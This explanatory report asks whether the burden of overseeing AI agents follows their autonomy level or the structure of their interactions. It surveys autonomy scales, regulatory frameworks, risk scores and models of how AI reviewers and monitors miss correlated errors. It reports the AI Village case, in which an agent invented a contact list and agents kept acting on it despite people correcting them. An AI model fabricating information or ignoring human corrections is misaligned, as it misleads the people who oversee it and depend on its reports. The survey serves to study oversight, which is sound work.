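# Does the Burden of Overseeing AI Agents Follow Their Autonomy Level or the Structure of Their Interactions?

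## Autonomy levels, interaction structure and oversight burden

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools or acting on other systems. It might search the web, run code, edit a spreadsheet or pay an invoice. The term has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI stresses completing tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much human supervision it needs. Regulators and companies often start from its autonomy level, which grades how much the system does without a person directing or approving it. A rival view starts from the interaction structure, or topology, which is a graph of who passes information or work to whom among agents, people and shared resources. The dispute is over which better predicts the oversight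 burden, roughly the human work needed to use the system safely.

### Three autonomy scales

Most later autonomy scales descend from the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how a person and a computer could divide control of a remote underwater vehicle and its manipulator arms. The original table ran to three pages, and most writers now use a condensed version, reprinted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). At level 1 the person does everything. The computer proposes all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its proposal if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the proposal before acting. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the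 person afterwards only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person.

The original table applied to "a single elemental decisive step", but later users applied it to whole systems. An agent that prepares a report takes hundreds of such steps, and it may operate at level 7 when opening a file and at level 5 when sending an email. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. A computer that only fetches options seems less autonomous than one that selects among them, but it may hold most of the power if it filters the list and the person has no other source. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.

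The best-known scale today is for cars and comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. It has six levels. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the system does all the driving under stated conditions, and a person need not watch the road but must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 the system also handles its own failures, for instance by pulling over, so the person can be a passenger. Level 5 removes the restriction to stated conditions.

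People often infer too much from a level on this scale. SAE International assigns the level based on the manufacturer's design intent and offers no test to verify it. A prototype designed for level 4 stays at level 4 even while a test driver supervises the entire trip. The levels are nominal categories, not a ranking, and imply no judgment about safety. They are also separate from the conditions of use. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather is a much harder engineering problem.

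*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for software agents by the user's role. It illustrates each level with the same model, tools and request, for a study of the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An *operator* plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms or completes code. A *collaborator* divides the plan with the agent and can take over any part of it. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it hits an obstacle, such as a missing password, or is about to do something consequential. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

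Since the same agent can run at any of the five levels, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, distinct from capability. They also distinguish it from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. A program that runs all day without supervision but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent that has many powerful tools but keeps stopping to ask has low autonomy and high agency.

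In their definition, the "user" is whoever issues the request, which may be another AI system. Four agents could therefore all hold the approver level while every approval comes from another agent rather than a person. How much control people have over the team depends on where they are in the graph, so it can't be determined from the agents' levels alone.

### Five structures for one task

Suppose four agents prepare a company's quarterly financial report. In the simplest division of labour, one collects the figures, one reconciles them, one writes the text and one checks it. If an agent copies the revenue figure from the wrong quarter, how far the mistake spreads and where someone could catch it depend on how the agents are arranged.

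In a pipeline, each agent hands its output to the next. The wrong figure passes through all three hand-offs unless somebody notices it. Each agent sees only what the previous one handed over, so the writer has no ledger to check the figure against. However, any hand-off is an obvious place for a checkpoint, where a person or a program must review the work before it proceeds.

In a centralised structure, one of the four agents is the coordinator, which assigns work to the other three and checks what they return. The coordinator now has a chance to catch the wrong figure. But because all the work passes through it, a coordinator that misreads the accounts can mislead all three workers at once.

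In an independent structure, the agents work without communicating, and a person or program combines their outputs at the end. All four agents might draft the full report, for example, and the final version would use the revenue figure that most of them found. A mistake by one agent would then show up as a disagreement between drafts, but a mistake shared by all four would not.

In a mesh, or decentralised structure, agents exchange messages directly. A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible channels, so ten agents have 45, compared with nine hand-offs in a pipeline of ten. The writer may receive the same wrong figure from both the reconciler and the checker and treat it as confirmed, although only one agent opened the ledger. No single channel carries every message, so a checkpoint on one channel cannot intercept them all.

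When several agents read and write the same store of data, called shared memory, they can influence one another without sending messages. If a shared spreadsheet contains a wrong figure, an agent that uses the figure may not know who entered it or when. A reviewer who reads only the message log will not see how the error spread.

Working systems often combine these forms, and people are part of the graph too. For example, a finance officer might correct a draft, and the agents might store her correction and base next quarter's draft on it. When she reviews that draft, she is partly reviewing her own earlier judgment, presented as the agents' work. She and the agents form a mixed feedback loop, which is a closed path of influence that contains at least one person and at least one AI agent.

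Researchers who compare such teams often report error amplification, which is how much more error a team produces than a single agent, but they measure it in different ways. One measure is the ratio of error rates, which is two if a single agent gets 4 numbers in 100 wrong and the team gets 8 wrong. Another counts how many paragraphs a single wrong number spoils, and it will give a different result for the same team. An amplification figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. The graph only determines where an error can spread, so experiments are needed to find which structure amplifies errors most.

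### What oversight burden is, and how to measure it

Oversight burden is the human time, attention and skill needed to keep the chance of an uncaught serious failure below a chosen limit. The burden depends partly on that limit. A finance office that accepts at most one materially false report in a thousand has more checking to do than one that accepts one in twenty, even if both use identical agents.

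Oversight burden is different from the risk of harm. An agent that makes one very large payment a month, always to the same supplier, carries high stakes, but a clerk can check the payment in a minute. Reconciling ten thousand small expense claims carries lower stakes but could take days to verify. The oversight a system needs can also differ from the oversight it gets. Under SAE International's rules, a level 3 driver who has fallen asleep still has the role of taking over, and a company could likewise count every approval click as oversight when the approver has stopped reading. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem at the approver level. Burden is also separate from blame. A finance officer's signature on a report makes clear who answers for it but doesn't make a wrong figure easier to find.

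All three scales grade how the design divides work between person and machine, so moving up a scale tends to mean less human involvement while the system runs. But the oversight a system needs can differ from the oversight it gets, and a higher level could need more if the work moves into testing before release, reading logs and repairing damage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, similarly reason that an agent that executes a predefined workflow may require little oversight, while one that acts independently may need stricter verification and monitoring. Sheridan and Verplank had earlier expected that as computers took over some human functions, the demands on the remaining ones would grow, and Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed how automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator.

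The most direct measure of burden is minutes of review per task. It should be reported with the number of serious errors the reviewers caught, because a reviewer who skims will look efficient. Counting the steps a reviewer has to read is easier, since software can do it from the logs, but three hundred routine steps may take less effort to review than five strange ones. For fleets of cars or drones, the natural measure is the number of systems one person can supervise. That number depends heavily on whether the systems need help at the same time, which an average doesn't show. Researchers can also give people the record of a run with a known fault and measure how often they identify the agent and step where it began. This comes closest to measuring the skill that interaction structure might require, though it covers only known faults.

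Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" that sets an agent's autonomy level by how much help it needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success threshold, a user gives approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the threshold. Using that help as the measure of burden would not fairly test whether burden follows autonomy level, because the agent that needs the least help gets the highest level by definition. A fair test has to take the level from the design, as SAE International does, and measure the burden separately.

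### Four competing claims

Let B(L, S, A) be the burden of overseeing a given task at a given failure limit. L is the autonomy level, S is the interaction structure, and A is the system's access, meaning what it can reach and whether its actions can be undone. The competing positions are then claims about how B changes with these variables.

The level claim is that B rises with L when S and A stay the same. To test it, one could run the same four agents twice, once with a person approving each entry in the accounts beforehand and once with a person being notified afterwards. If reviewers need no more work in the second case to keep uncaught serious errors under the same limit, that counts against the claim.

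According to the structure claim, B changes with S when L and A stay the same. One could test this by comparing, for example, four approver-level agents in a pipeline with the same four in a mesh. It would count against the claim if reviewers took equally long and found the origin of a fault equally often in both. Johnson and colleagues come close to this position when they call levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" for designing human-machine teams and propose to organise design around interdependence instead. However, their argument is about design and includes no measurements of review work.

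The interaction claim is that the burden added by raising the autonomy level, B(L₂, S, A) − B(L₁, S, A), differs from one structure to the next. Removing approvals might add little burden in a pipeline that keeps a good checkpoint but a great deal in a mesh. Feng and colleagues make a similar suggestion in passing, that a team made up entirely of observer-level agents may communicate so sparsely that it becomes difficult to steer, debug and audit. If a step up in level added about the same burden in every structure, the claim would be false, and researchers could study the two factors separately.

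The access claim is that A matters more than either L or S. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's work can be used to support it, although they also defend the use of autonomy levels. They grade an agent's "efficacy" from 0 to 5 by combining how much it can change its surroundings with the kind of surroundings it has (simulated, mediated by people, or physical). An agent with narrow powers over physical objects and one with moderate powers that work only through human intermediaries both score 3. Similarly, Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn revenue by itself and one that can do so after a single click of approval pose similar risks, despite the difference in level. The obvious way to test the access claim is to keep the agents and their connections the same and move them from a test copy of the accounts to the live ones.

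Part of the access claim is true by definition. If a system can do nothing serious, the chance of an uncaught serious failure is zero and so is the burden, whatever the system's autonomy level or interaction structure. For systems that can do serious damage, the question is open, and the answer may depend on the range of access and autonomy levels a study covers. A study that compares a sandbox with a bank's payment system, but includes only two neighbouring autonomy levels, will make access look decisive almost regardless of the facts.

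Level and structure are also harder to separate than the notation suggests. Between levels 5 and 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same person and computer remain in contact, but the computer goes from informing the person before it acts to informing them afterward. At level 10, the person is no longer in the graph. A study that compares the bottom of a scale with the top therefore changes the structure as well, and its result cannot be attributed to autonomy alone. Comparisons between middle levels will give the cleanest evidence on the level claim.

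### Perrow and the structural view

The best-known source of the idea that connections can matter more than components is the study of industrial accidents. In 1979, much of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow found no general theory that explained the accident, so he developed his own. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine "interactive complexity" with "tight coupling". In an interactively complex system, separate failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, each part affects the others quickly, leaving little time to stop and think.

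The course text *Book Review* describes how this worked at the plant. Pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped. The emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed two days before, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. All this happened within thirteen seconds. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, operators could easily have handled each failure by itself, and it took the insight of a new arrival some two hours later to keep the whole core from melting. The operators had time and were paying attention, but they lacked a correct picture of how the parts were affecting one another. A count of review minutes can miss this kind of difficulty.

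Perrow's two properties vary separately. An assembly line is linear, because a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant that reuses waste heat from one stage in another is complex. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find another teacher or delay a decision. By analogy, a pipeline of agents without checkpoints resembles the dam, because one bad output affects every later step but an investigator can trace it. A fast mesh of agents with shared memory is closer to a reactor, which is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow also warned that extra safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident, which would apply to adding a fifth agent to check the other four.

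The analogy gives the structure claim only limited support. Perrow set out to explain accidents and did not measure the supervision needed to prevent them. A competing school, High Reliability Theory, puts more weight on training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every rank. *Accidents, Normal* also describes accidents of the Three Mile Island type as rare compared with ordinary component failures. Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez are not of this type, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes.

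Perrow also treats the size of a disaster separately from the structure that produces the accident. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed at least 4,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a disaster on that scale because some other condition was missing. For example, the wind blew the gas away from people, or few people lived nearby.

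## What standards, laws and risk scores assume

Most laws, standards and company frameworks tie oversight to autonomy, risk or both, and several writers on AI agents cite the levels of driving automation as a precedent. Perrow's terms, complexity and coupling, seldom appear in the laws, standards or frameworks.

### What the driving levels are for

SAE International lists four purposes for the levels in J3016: to clarify the driver's role while the system is engaged, settle questions of scope for people who write laws and policies, give engineers a framework for specifications, and make communication easier. The list does not include ranking systems by risk or setting an amount of supervision. J3016's first guiding principle is that the document should be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". *Automated Driving*, SAE International's leaflet on the 2014 first edition, likewise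 calls the levels technical rather than legal.

Under SAE International's definitions, a driving feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to take over when something goes wrong counts as level 3 rather than level 4. SAE International says this classification does not imply that the feature is unsafe.

The J3016 levels would make an odd scale for oversight, because the user supervises less as the level rises. A regulator may have good reasons to demand more testing of cars at higher levels, but J3016 does not provide them.

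SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly because it hides whether a vehicle depends on outside entities for important functions, such as collecting data. SAE calls a vehicle that does so cooperative rather than autonomous. Two vehicles at the same level of automation can therefore depend on other systems to very different degrees, which bears on the claim that the burden of oversight follows the structure of interactions.

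### Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bases its human oversight requirement partly on a system's autonomy. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include some systems used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The article's third paragraph requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

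The paragraph does not rank these three factors or explain how to weigh them against each other, so a company with a highly autonomous, low-risk system and a closely supervised, high-risk one cannot tell from it which needs more oversight. It does not mention interaction structure, although a regulator could reasonably treat a mesh of agents as part of the context of use. The paragraph creates a duty, so it is not evidence that the burden of oversight actually rises with autonomy.

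The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk systems in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

There is also no settled way to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a recruiter is able to override a hiring system, but finding out how often she does so when the system is wrong takes an experiment. Running that experiment at two autonomy levels would begin to test the assumption in Article 14(3).

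### Proportionality in agent frameworks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite vehicle regulation as a precedent for tailoring rules to autonomy, and they adapt the driving levels to agents in general. Without such gradations, they argue, regulators would hold very different agents to the same standard, needlessly burdening some and leaving dangerous gaps in the rules for others. This is a good argument for distinguishing between agents, but it applies equally well to any other property on which they differ. In fact, they think "the most rigorous oversight" is warranted for systems at the top of their efficacy scale, such as controllers of critical infrastructure.

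Agents that can only observe always score 0 on this scale, and for other agents each step up in power or surroundings adds one point. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose these values by judgement and call them heuristics. They suggest that the weightings may need adjusting, perhaps with speed or reversibility added. The zero for observers is hard to defend when agents work in a team, because an agent that only reads the ledger can still lose the company money by passing a wrong figure to an agent that pays invoices.

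*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy. Its five levels depend on how much of a program's flow the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between branches, then selects tools and their inputs, then decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. This scale differs from Feng and colleagues' because an agent that writes and runs code could still have a person directing it throughout.

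To support the claim, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from sources such as industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted these under 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy, and judged how rising autonomy affects each one. They concluded that it amplifies the risk for nine values and brings both risks and benefits for the other five. These ratings rest on judgement rather than incident counts or measured error rates, and they concern risk rather than the burden of oversight.

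Some of their examples fit the other claims at least as well. They warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, but that danger comes largely from the connection. They also recount a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a reason to keep people in control, but structure mattered too, because those people needed a second warning system that did not share the first one's mistake.

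*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives companies a procedure for applying proportionality. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels and adds, without offering evidence, that higher levels "demand correspondingly more rigorous governance controls". An assessor scores each system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, one of which is autonomy. Others concern access, such as which systems the agent reaches and whether its actions can be undone, or structure, such as whether its actions form chains or feedback loops and whether it supervises other agents. A system is placed in the high-risk tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or has observer-level autonomy.

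An observer-level agent that summarises public news for one reader and cannot change anything falls in the same tier as an agent that makes irreversible bank transfers. Liu and colleagues accept such results because they do not want a low average to hide one serious risk. They also use an average to separate low from medium risk, but under their published rules it never changes the result, because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2, and a single 2 already makes the system medium risk.

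A team of agents takes the highest tier of any member, so if a company rearranges four agents from a pipeline into a mesh, the team stays in the same tier unless the change alters an agent's own scores. Liu and colleagues drew the twelve dimensions from existing governance frameworks and set the thresholds by judgement rather than from data on failures or review work.

### Capability and permission

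An autonomy level can mean what an agent is able to do without help, or what its owner allows it to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) proposes a separate scale for each. Capability runs from C1, for a model that recognises patterns when called, to C5, for an agent that could run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1, where a person starts every task, to A5, where people only set policies in advance.

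An agent's permission level cannot exceed its capability level, so a C3 agent can receive A3 at most. Reviewers then consider the possible impact, whether actions are reversible and who is accountable, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the project needs a redesign.

One number cannot represent both an agent's ability and its permission, because the two can differ. Suppose an accounting agent could close the books by itself, but its owner requires approval for every entry. If the company rates it 4 for its ability, a reviewer may assume that nobody checks the entries, while a rating of 3 for its permission would not show what the agent could do if someone removed the approval step. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar case from their own company, in which reviewers gave a data-engineering agent a high capability level and deliberately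 restricted it to a lower permission level. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation blurs the two by using a test of ability to set an autonomy level.

Permission is the more relevant of the two for the level claim, which concerns how much a system does without approval. However, Zheng and colleagues' permission scale also includes access. At A3, actions need a person's approval unless they are reversible or come with some means of limiting the harm. The levels are also defined so that, from A1 to A5, the agent's scope widens from a single task to the whole organisation and its actions become less reversible. If a study found that A5 agents needed more oversight than A1 agents, the result would not show whether the missing approvals or the wider reach was responsible.

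In the framework's own examples, a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository are reversible because the system keeps earlier versions, but the commands an agent sends to an industrial chemical process are not. Two agents could therefore need very different precautions even if they work with equally little approval. The framework has no numerical weights, and the decision about acceptable risk depends on the company's questionnaires and its reviewers' judgement.

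### A risk score with a graph term

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, add structure to a numerical score for AI agents in financial institutions. They first score each agent on its own properties:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the agent's potential impact, from 1 for looking up information to 10 for direct control of a trading or credit system. A is autonomy, not access, and runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. T scores the agent's tools, adding half a point for each tool that reads internal data and five for each tool with irreversible effects, such as a wire transfer, up to a total of 20. The highest possible R is 38. Agents with 28.5 or more are in the top risk tier, and those below 15.2 are in the bottom tier.

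Narayanan and Nagaraj then draw a graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. If an agent fails its behavioural test, the system blocks all the agents downstream of it and raises their scores:

Composite score = R + 15F + 5B

F is the number of failed agents upstream and B is the number of blocked ones.

One of their examples is an agent that monitors trading limits, with I = 7, A = 4 and T = 8. Its own score is 0.6 × (7 × 4) + 0.4 × 8 = 20.0, which puts it in the middle tier. The monitor relies on an agent that executes trades, and when that agent fails its test, the monitor's composite score rises to 35.0. The score of an agent further downstream, which formats reports, rises from 4.8 to 29.8 because it now has one failed and two blocked agents upstream.

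That 29.8 is above the top-tier threshold, but the formatter stays in the bottom tier because the tier depends only on R. The tier also determines how thoroughly the company tests an agent before use, with a top-tier agent needing at least 500 sample records of its reasoning and a bottom-tier agent needing 50. Structure therefore affects which agents stop after a failure, but not how much testing they get beforehand. Until something fails, F and B are zero, so the same agents get the same scores however the company connects them.

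The graph also leaves out people, so the finance officer whose corrections shape the next quarter's draft would not appear in it. It cannot contain loops either, so Narayanan and Nagaraj replace each loop with repeated copies of the agents, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Because the formula multiplies impact by autonomy, one more autonomy level adds 6 points to the score of an agent with an impact of 10 but only 1.2 points to that of one with an impact of 2. Autonomy plausibly matters more when an agent can do more damage, but the definition of an impact of 10 already includes a lack of human confirmation, so the score partly counts autonomy twice.

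Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the weights themselves. They had no operational data, and they advise institutions to use such data to calibrate the limit on T. They illustrate the method with a simulation of 17 invented agents, in which one failure blocks exactly the six agents downstream. The simulation confirms that the program follows its rule, but it cannot show how far a real error would spread or how long a person would need to find it.

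### Tiers of shared governance

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Its three tiers are based on the links between agents. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet in open environments with no central authority. Two closely supervised agents from different companies can therefore belong to a higher tier than a team of highly autonomous agents inside one company.

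These tiers describe who has authority over the links, which is only part of interaction structure. For example, a pipeline and a mesh inside the same company are both in the first tier. Reid and colleagues assign no numerical weights. They chose which risks to include based on current evidence and consulted companies about their practice. They found that companies rarely set out to connect agents to each other, and that customer-facing systems with several agents typically use simple hand-offs. Experience with more complicated structures is therefore limited.

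For single agents, Reid and colleagues refer organisations to existing guidance, including the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released in 2026. They cite it to support an access control under which a company should manage agents within its existing identity and permission systems and not let them use an employee's credentials.

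Their framework also distinguishes two ways human oversight can fail even when one organisation controls everything. One is oversight saturation, which occurs when agents act faster than people can review. Reviewers begin to trust the output, grow tired of approval requests and may eventually lose the skill to judge the work. More agents produce more activity, so a large team can saturate its reviewers even if each agent has a low autonomy level. Requiring more approvals could then make the problem worse. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's load and letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, so that people can concentrate on those that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar. The framework is organised around links, but it still directs human attention partly according to access.

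Oversight illegibility occurs when a reviewer can read each agent's log but cannot work out why the team reached its decision, because the reasoning is spread across several agents and hand-offs. Extra reviewers may not help if none can reconstruct that reasoning. Suggested remedies include a standard, readable format for hand-offs and a graph of how information flows between agents.

Reid and colleagues propose a different test for each failure. For saturation, they suggest planting known errors in the stream of work and comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what they catch when they have enough time. For illegibility, they suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished piece of work and recording how accurately and quickly they do it. A company that ran both tests on the same agents in two interaction structures would have direct evidence on whether the oversight burden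 follows structure.

Reid and colleagues also describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file for it. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. The people had found the error but could not easily correct it while the shared files still appeared to support it, so neither saturation nor illegibility was the main problem. This is a single case, and each agent also had its own persistent memory, so the shared files may not have been the only reason the belief persisted.

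## Models of error and review

Researchers can easily change the autonomy level or the interaction structure in a model while keeping everything else fixed, which is hard to do in a working company. The models below calculate the chance of failure, and some also calculate how far review would lower it.

### A Bayesian model of automation risk

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from a decision into three factors:

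E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1 (A does not mean access here). E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The formula follows from assuming that harm requires a failure and that automation does not change how often the system fails.

Their worked example uses invented numbers for a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If the lender is highly automated and 85% of failures go through, it can expect to lose $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers stop all but 15% of failures, the expected loss is $225,000.

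Srivastava and Sah predict that higher automation will go with more harm, and they leave testing this to future work on incident data. Their formula does not imply the prediction, since it holds whether P(H | F, A) rises or falls with A. The prediction is partly true by definition, because they define A as the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has to decide, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. More failures will lead to harm if people are slow to detect them and the system is hard to override.

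Interaction structure could affect all three factors without appearing as a separate term. If the "system" is a team, P(F) depends on how the team combines its members' work, and P(H | F, A) depends on whether there is a checkpoint between the failure and the action. On severity, Srivastava and Sah note that an agent's failure may compound over several actions before anyone detects it. Suppose a company rearranges four agents from a pipeline into a mesh, and its staff then take longer to notice a wrong figure. The value of A rises even though nobody has given the agents more authority, and researchers using this scale would attribute the extra harm to automation.

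The model also concerns harm rather than oversight burden. Its cost formula includes spending on human oversight, which falls as automation rises, but this spending reflects how much oversight the lender gets, not how much it needs.

### An error bound for two structures

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives a team's failure probability from its structure. Each of n agents does a separate part of a task and makes an error with probability p. The result fails if at least one error survives. Error amplification here means the team's failure probability divided by p.

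In an independent structure, the step that combines the agents' work receives only their finished outputs and catches no errors. If each of n agents errs independently with probability p, the probability that none errs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. Amplification, the team's failure probability divided by p, is therefore at most n.

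In a centralised structure, the coordinator can compare the outputs with one another and with the original task. If it catches a share d of the errors, each agent contributes an uncaught error with probability p(1 − d). The team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ, and amplification is at most n(1 − d). When errors are rare, a coordinator that catches half of them roughly halves the team's failure rate.

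The proof assumes that the agents err independently and that the coordinator's catch rate is the same for every part. It also leaves out some failures of real coordinators, such as making their own mistakes, rejecting good work and failing to repair errors they find. The bound does not apply to agents that each draft the whole report and then vote, because the others can outvote an isolated error. In a controlled experiment, independent teams amplified errors more than centralised ones, but Banu warns against reading the measured factors as values of n or d.

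### Four agents and one report

Suppose that each of the four agents preparing the quarterly report errs with probability 0.05, and that one surviving error spoils the report.

| Review | Reviews per report | Chance of a spoiled report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185 |
| Coordinator catches 80% of errors | 4, one for each part | 1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.039 |
| Person catches 80% of spoiled reports | 1, of the whole report | 0.185 × 0.2 = 0.037 |
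| Both, missing errors independently | 5 | 0.039 × 0.2 = 0.008 |

The coordinator and the person do almost equally well. They differ slightly because the coordinator has to catch both errors when a report contains two, while the calculation assumes that a person who notices the report is spoiled gets everything in it fixed. If she caught each error separately with probability 0.8, her result would also be 0.039.

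The single review covers all four parts, so if reading time depends on length, it involves about as much reading as four separate reviews. The larger difference is that the final review takes human time and an AI coordinator's work does not. But the coordinator also adds a source of error. If it spoils 5% of reports by itself, the failure probability rises from 0.039 to 0.087.

Autonomy affects the calculation by changing when the person reviews the report. An approver reads it before it goes out, while someone who is only notified reads it afterwards. The later review still reduces lasting failures from 0.185 to 0.037 if the company can withdraw a bad report without damage. Otherwise the figure stays at 0.185, however carefully the person reads. In this example, moving from approval to notification matters only when the action is irreversible, which favours the access claim.

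The example also shows the kind of pattern the interaction claim predicts. Removing the human review adds about 15 spoiled reports per hundred without a coordinator, but only about 3 with one. On a proportional scale there is no interaction, because failures rise fivefold either way. A study of real teams would have to choose between the absolute and proportional scales before looking at its results.

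### Shared blind spots

The agents' errors may not be independent. If all four rely on the same ledger, and either all err or none does, the chance of a spoiled report without review falls from 0.185 to 0.05. The bad reports that remain are harder to recognise, however, because a coordinator that looks for disagreements would find none.

Correlation between the agents and their reviewer is more damaging. Banu gives the probability that an agent errs and the reviewer misses the error as:

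pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here q is the reviewer's overall miss rate and ρ is the correlation between errors and misses. With p = 0.05, q = 0.2 and no correlation, the result is the 0.01 used above. A correlation of 0.2 raises the result to 0.027 and the team's failure probability from 0.039 to 0.105. At 0.46, the highest correlation possible with these values of p and q, the coordinator misses every error and the team's failure probability returns to 0.185.

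Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models answers that must pass several checks in a row. In one example, half of the answers are wrong before any checks, and each check lets through 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checks, the figure is 4.7%, about twenty times as high. The wrong answers that pass the first checks tend to be ones this kind of reviewer misses, so each further check catches a smaller share of those that remain.

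If one type of reviewer can never detect certain errors, adding more reviewers of that type won't catch them. Suppose that 10% of the four agents' errors are invisible to every AI reviewer the company can buy. Then at least 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2%, of reports will be spoiled, however many of these reviewers it adds. To keep spoiled reports to 1%, the company would need a different kind of check.

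There is good evidence that AI models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The correlation was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

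A reviewer from another developer may still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by an AI model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A catch rate of 80% looks optimistic for the models tested, though newer models have since overtaken them. At 56.7%, the four-agent team would spoil 8.4% of its reports.

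Reviewers' sources may matter more than the choice of models. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two small models check proposed actions, such as database changes, that needed approval from both. When two copies of one model read the same source, which was often out of date, they approved 74.2% of the unsafe actions. Using two different models reduced the rate to 62.9%, and having one of those two read an independent source reduced it to 22.9%. This supports the structure claim, since a shared source is a link in the graph. The benefit did not appear in another test on financial questions, where the small models were poor judges of the answers.

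In the same experiment, the method that the researchers designed to keep unsafe actions below 5% of tasks got them down to 1.9%, but it passed 31.4% of tasks to a person. The researchers assumed that this person never makes a mistake, so reaching 1.9% in practice would probably take more human help.

### What extra layers lose and protect

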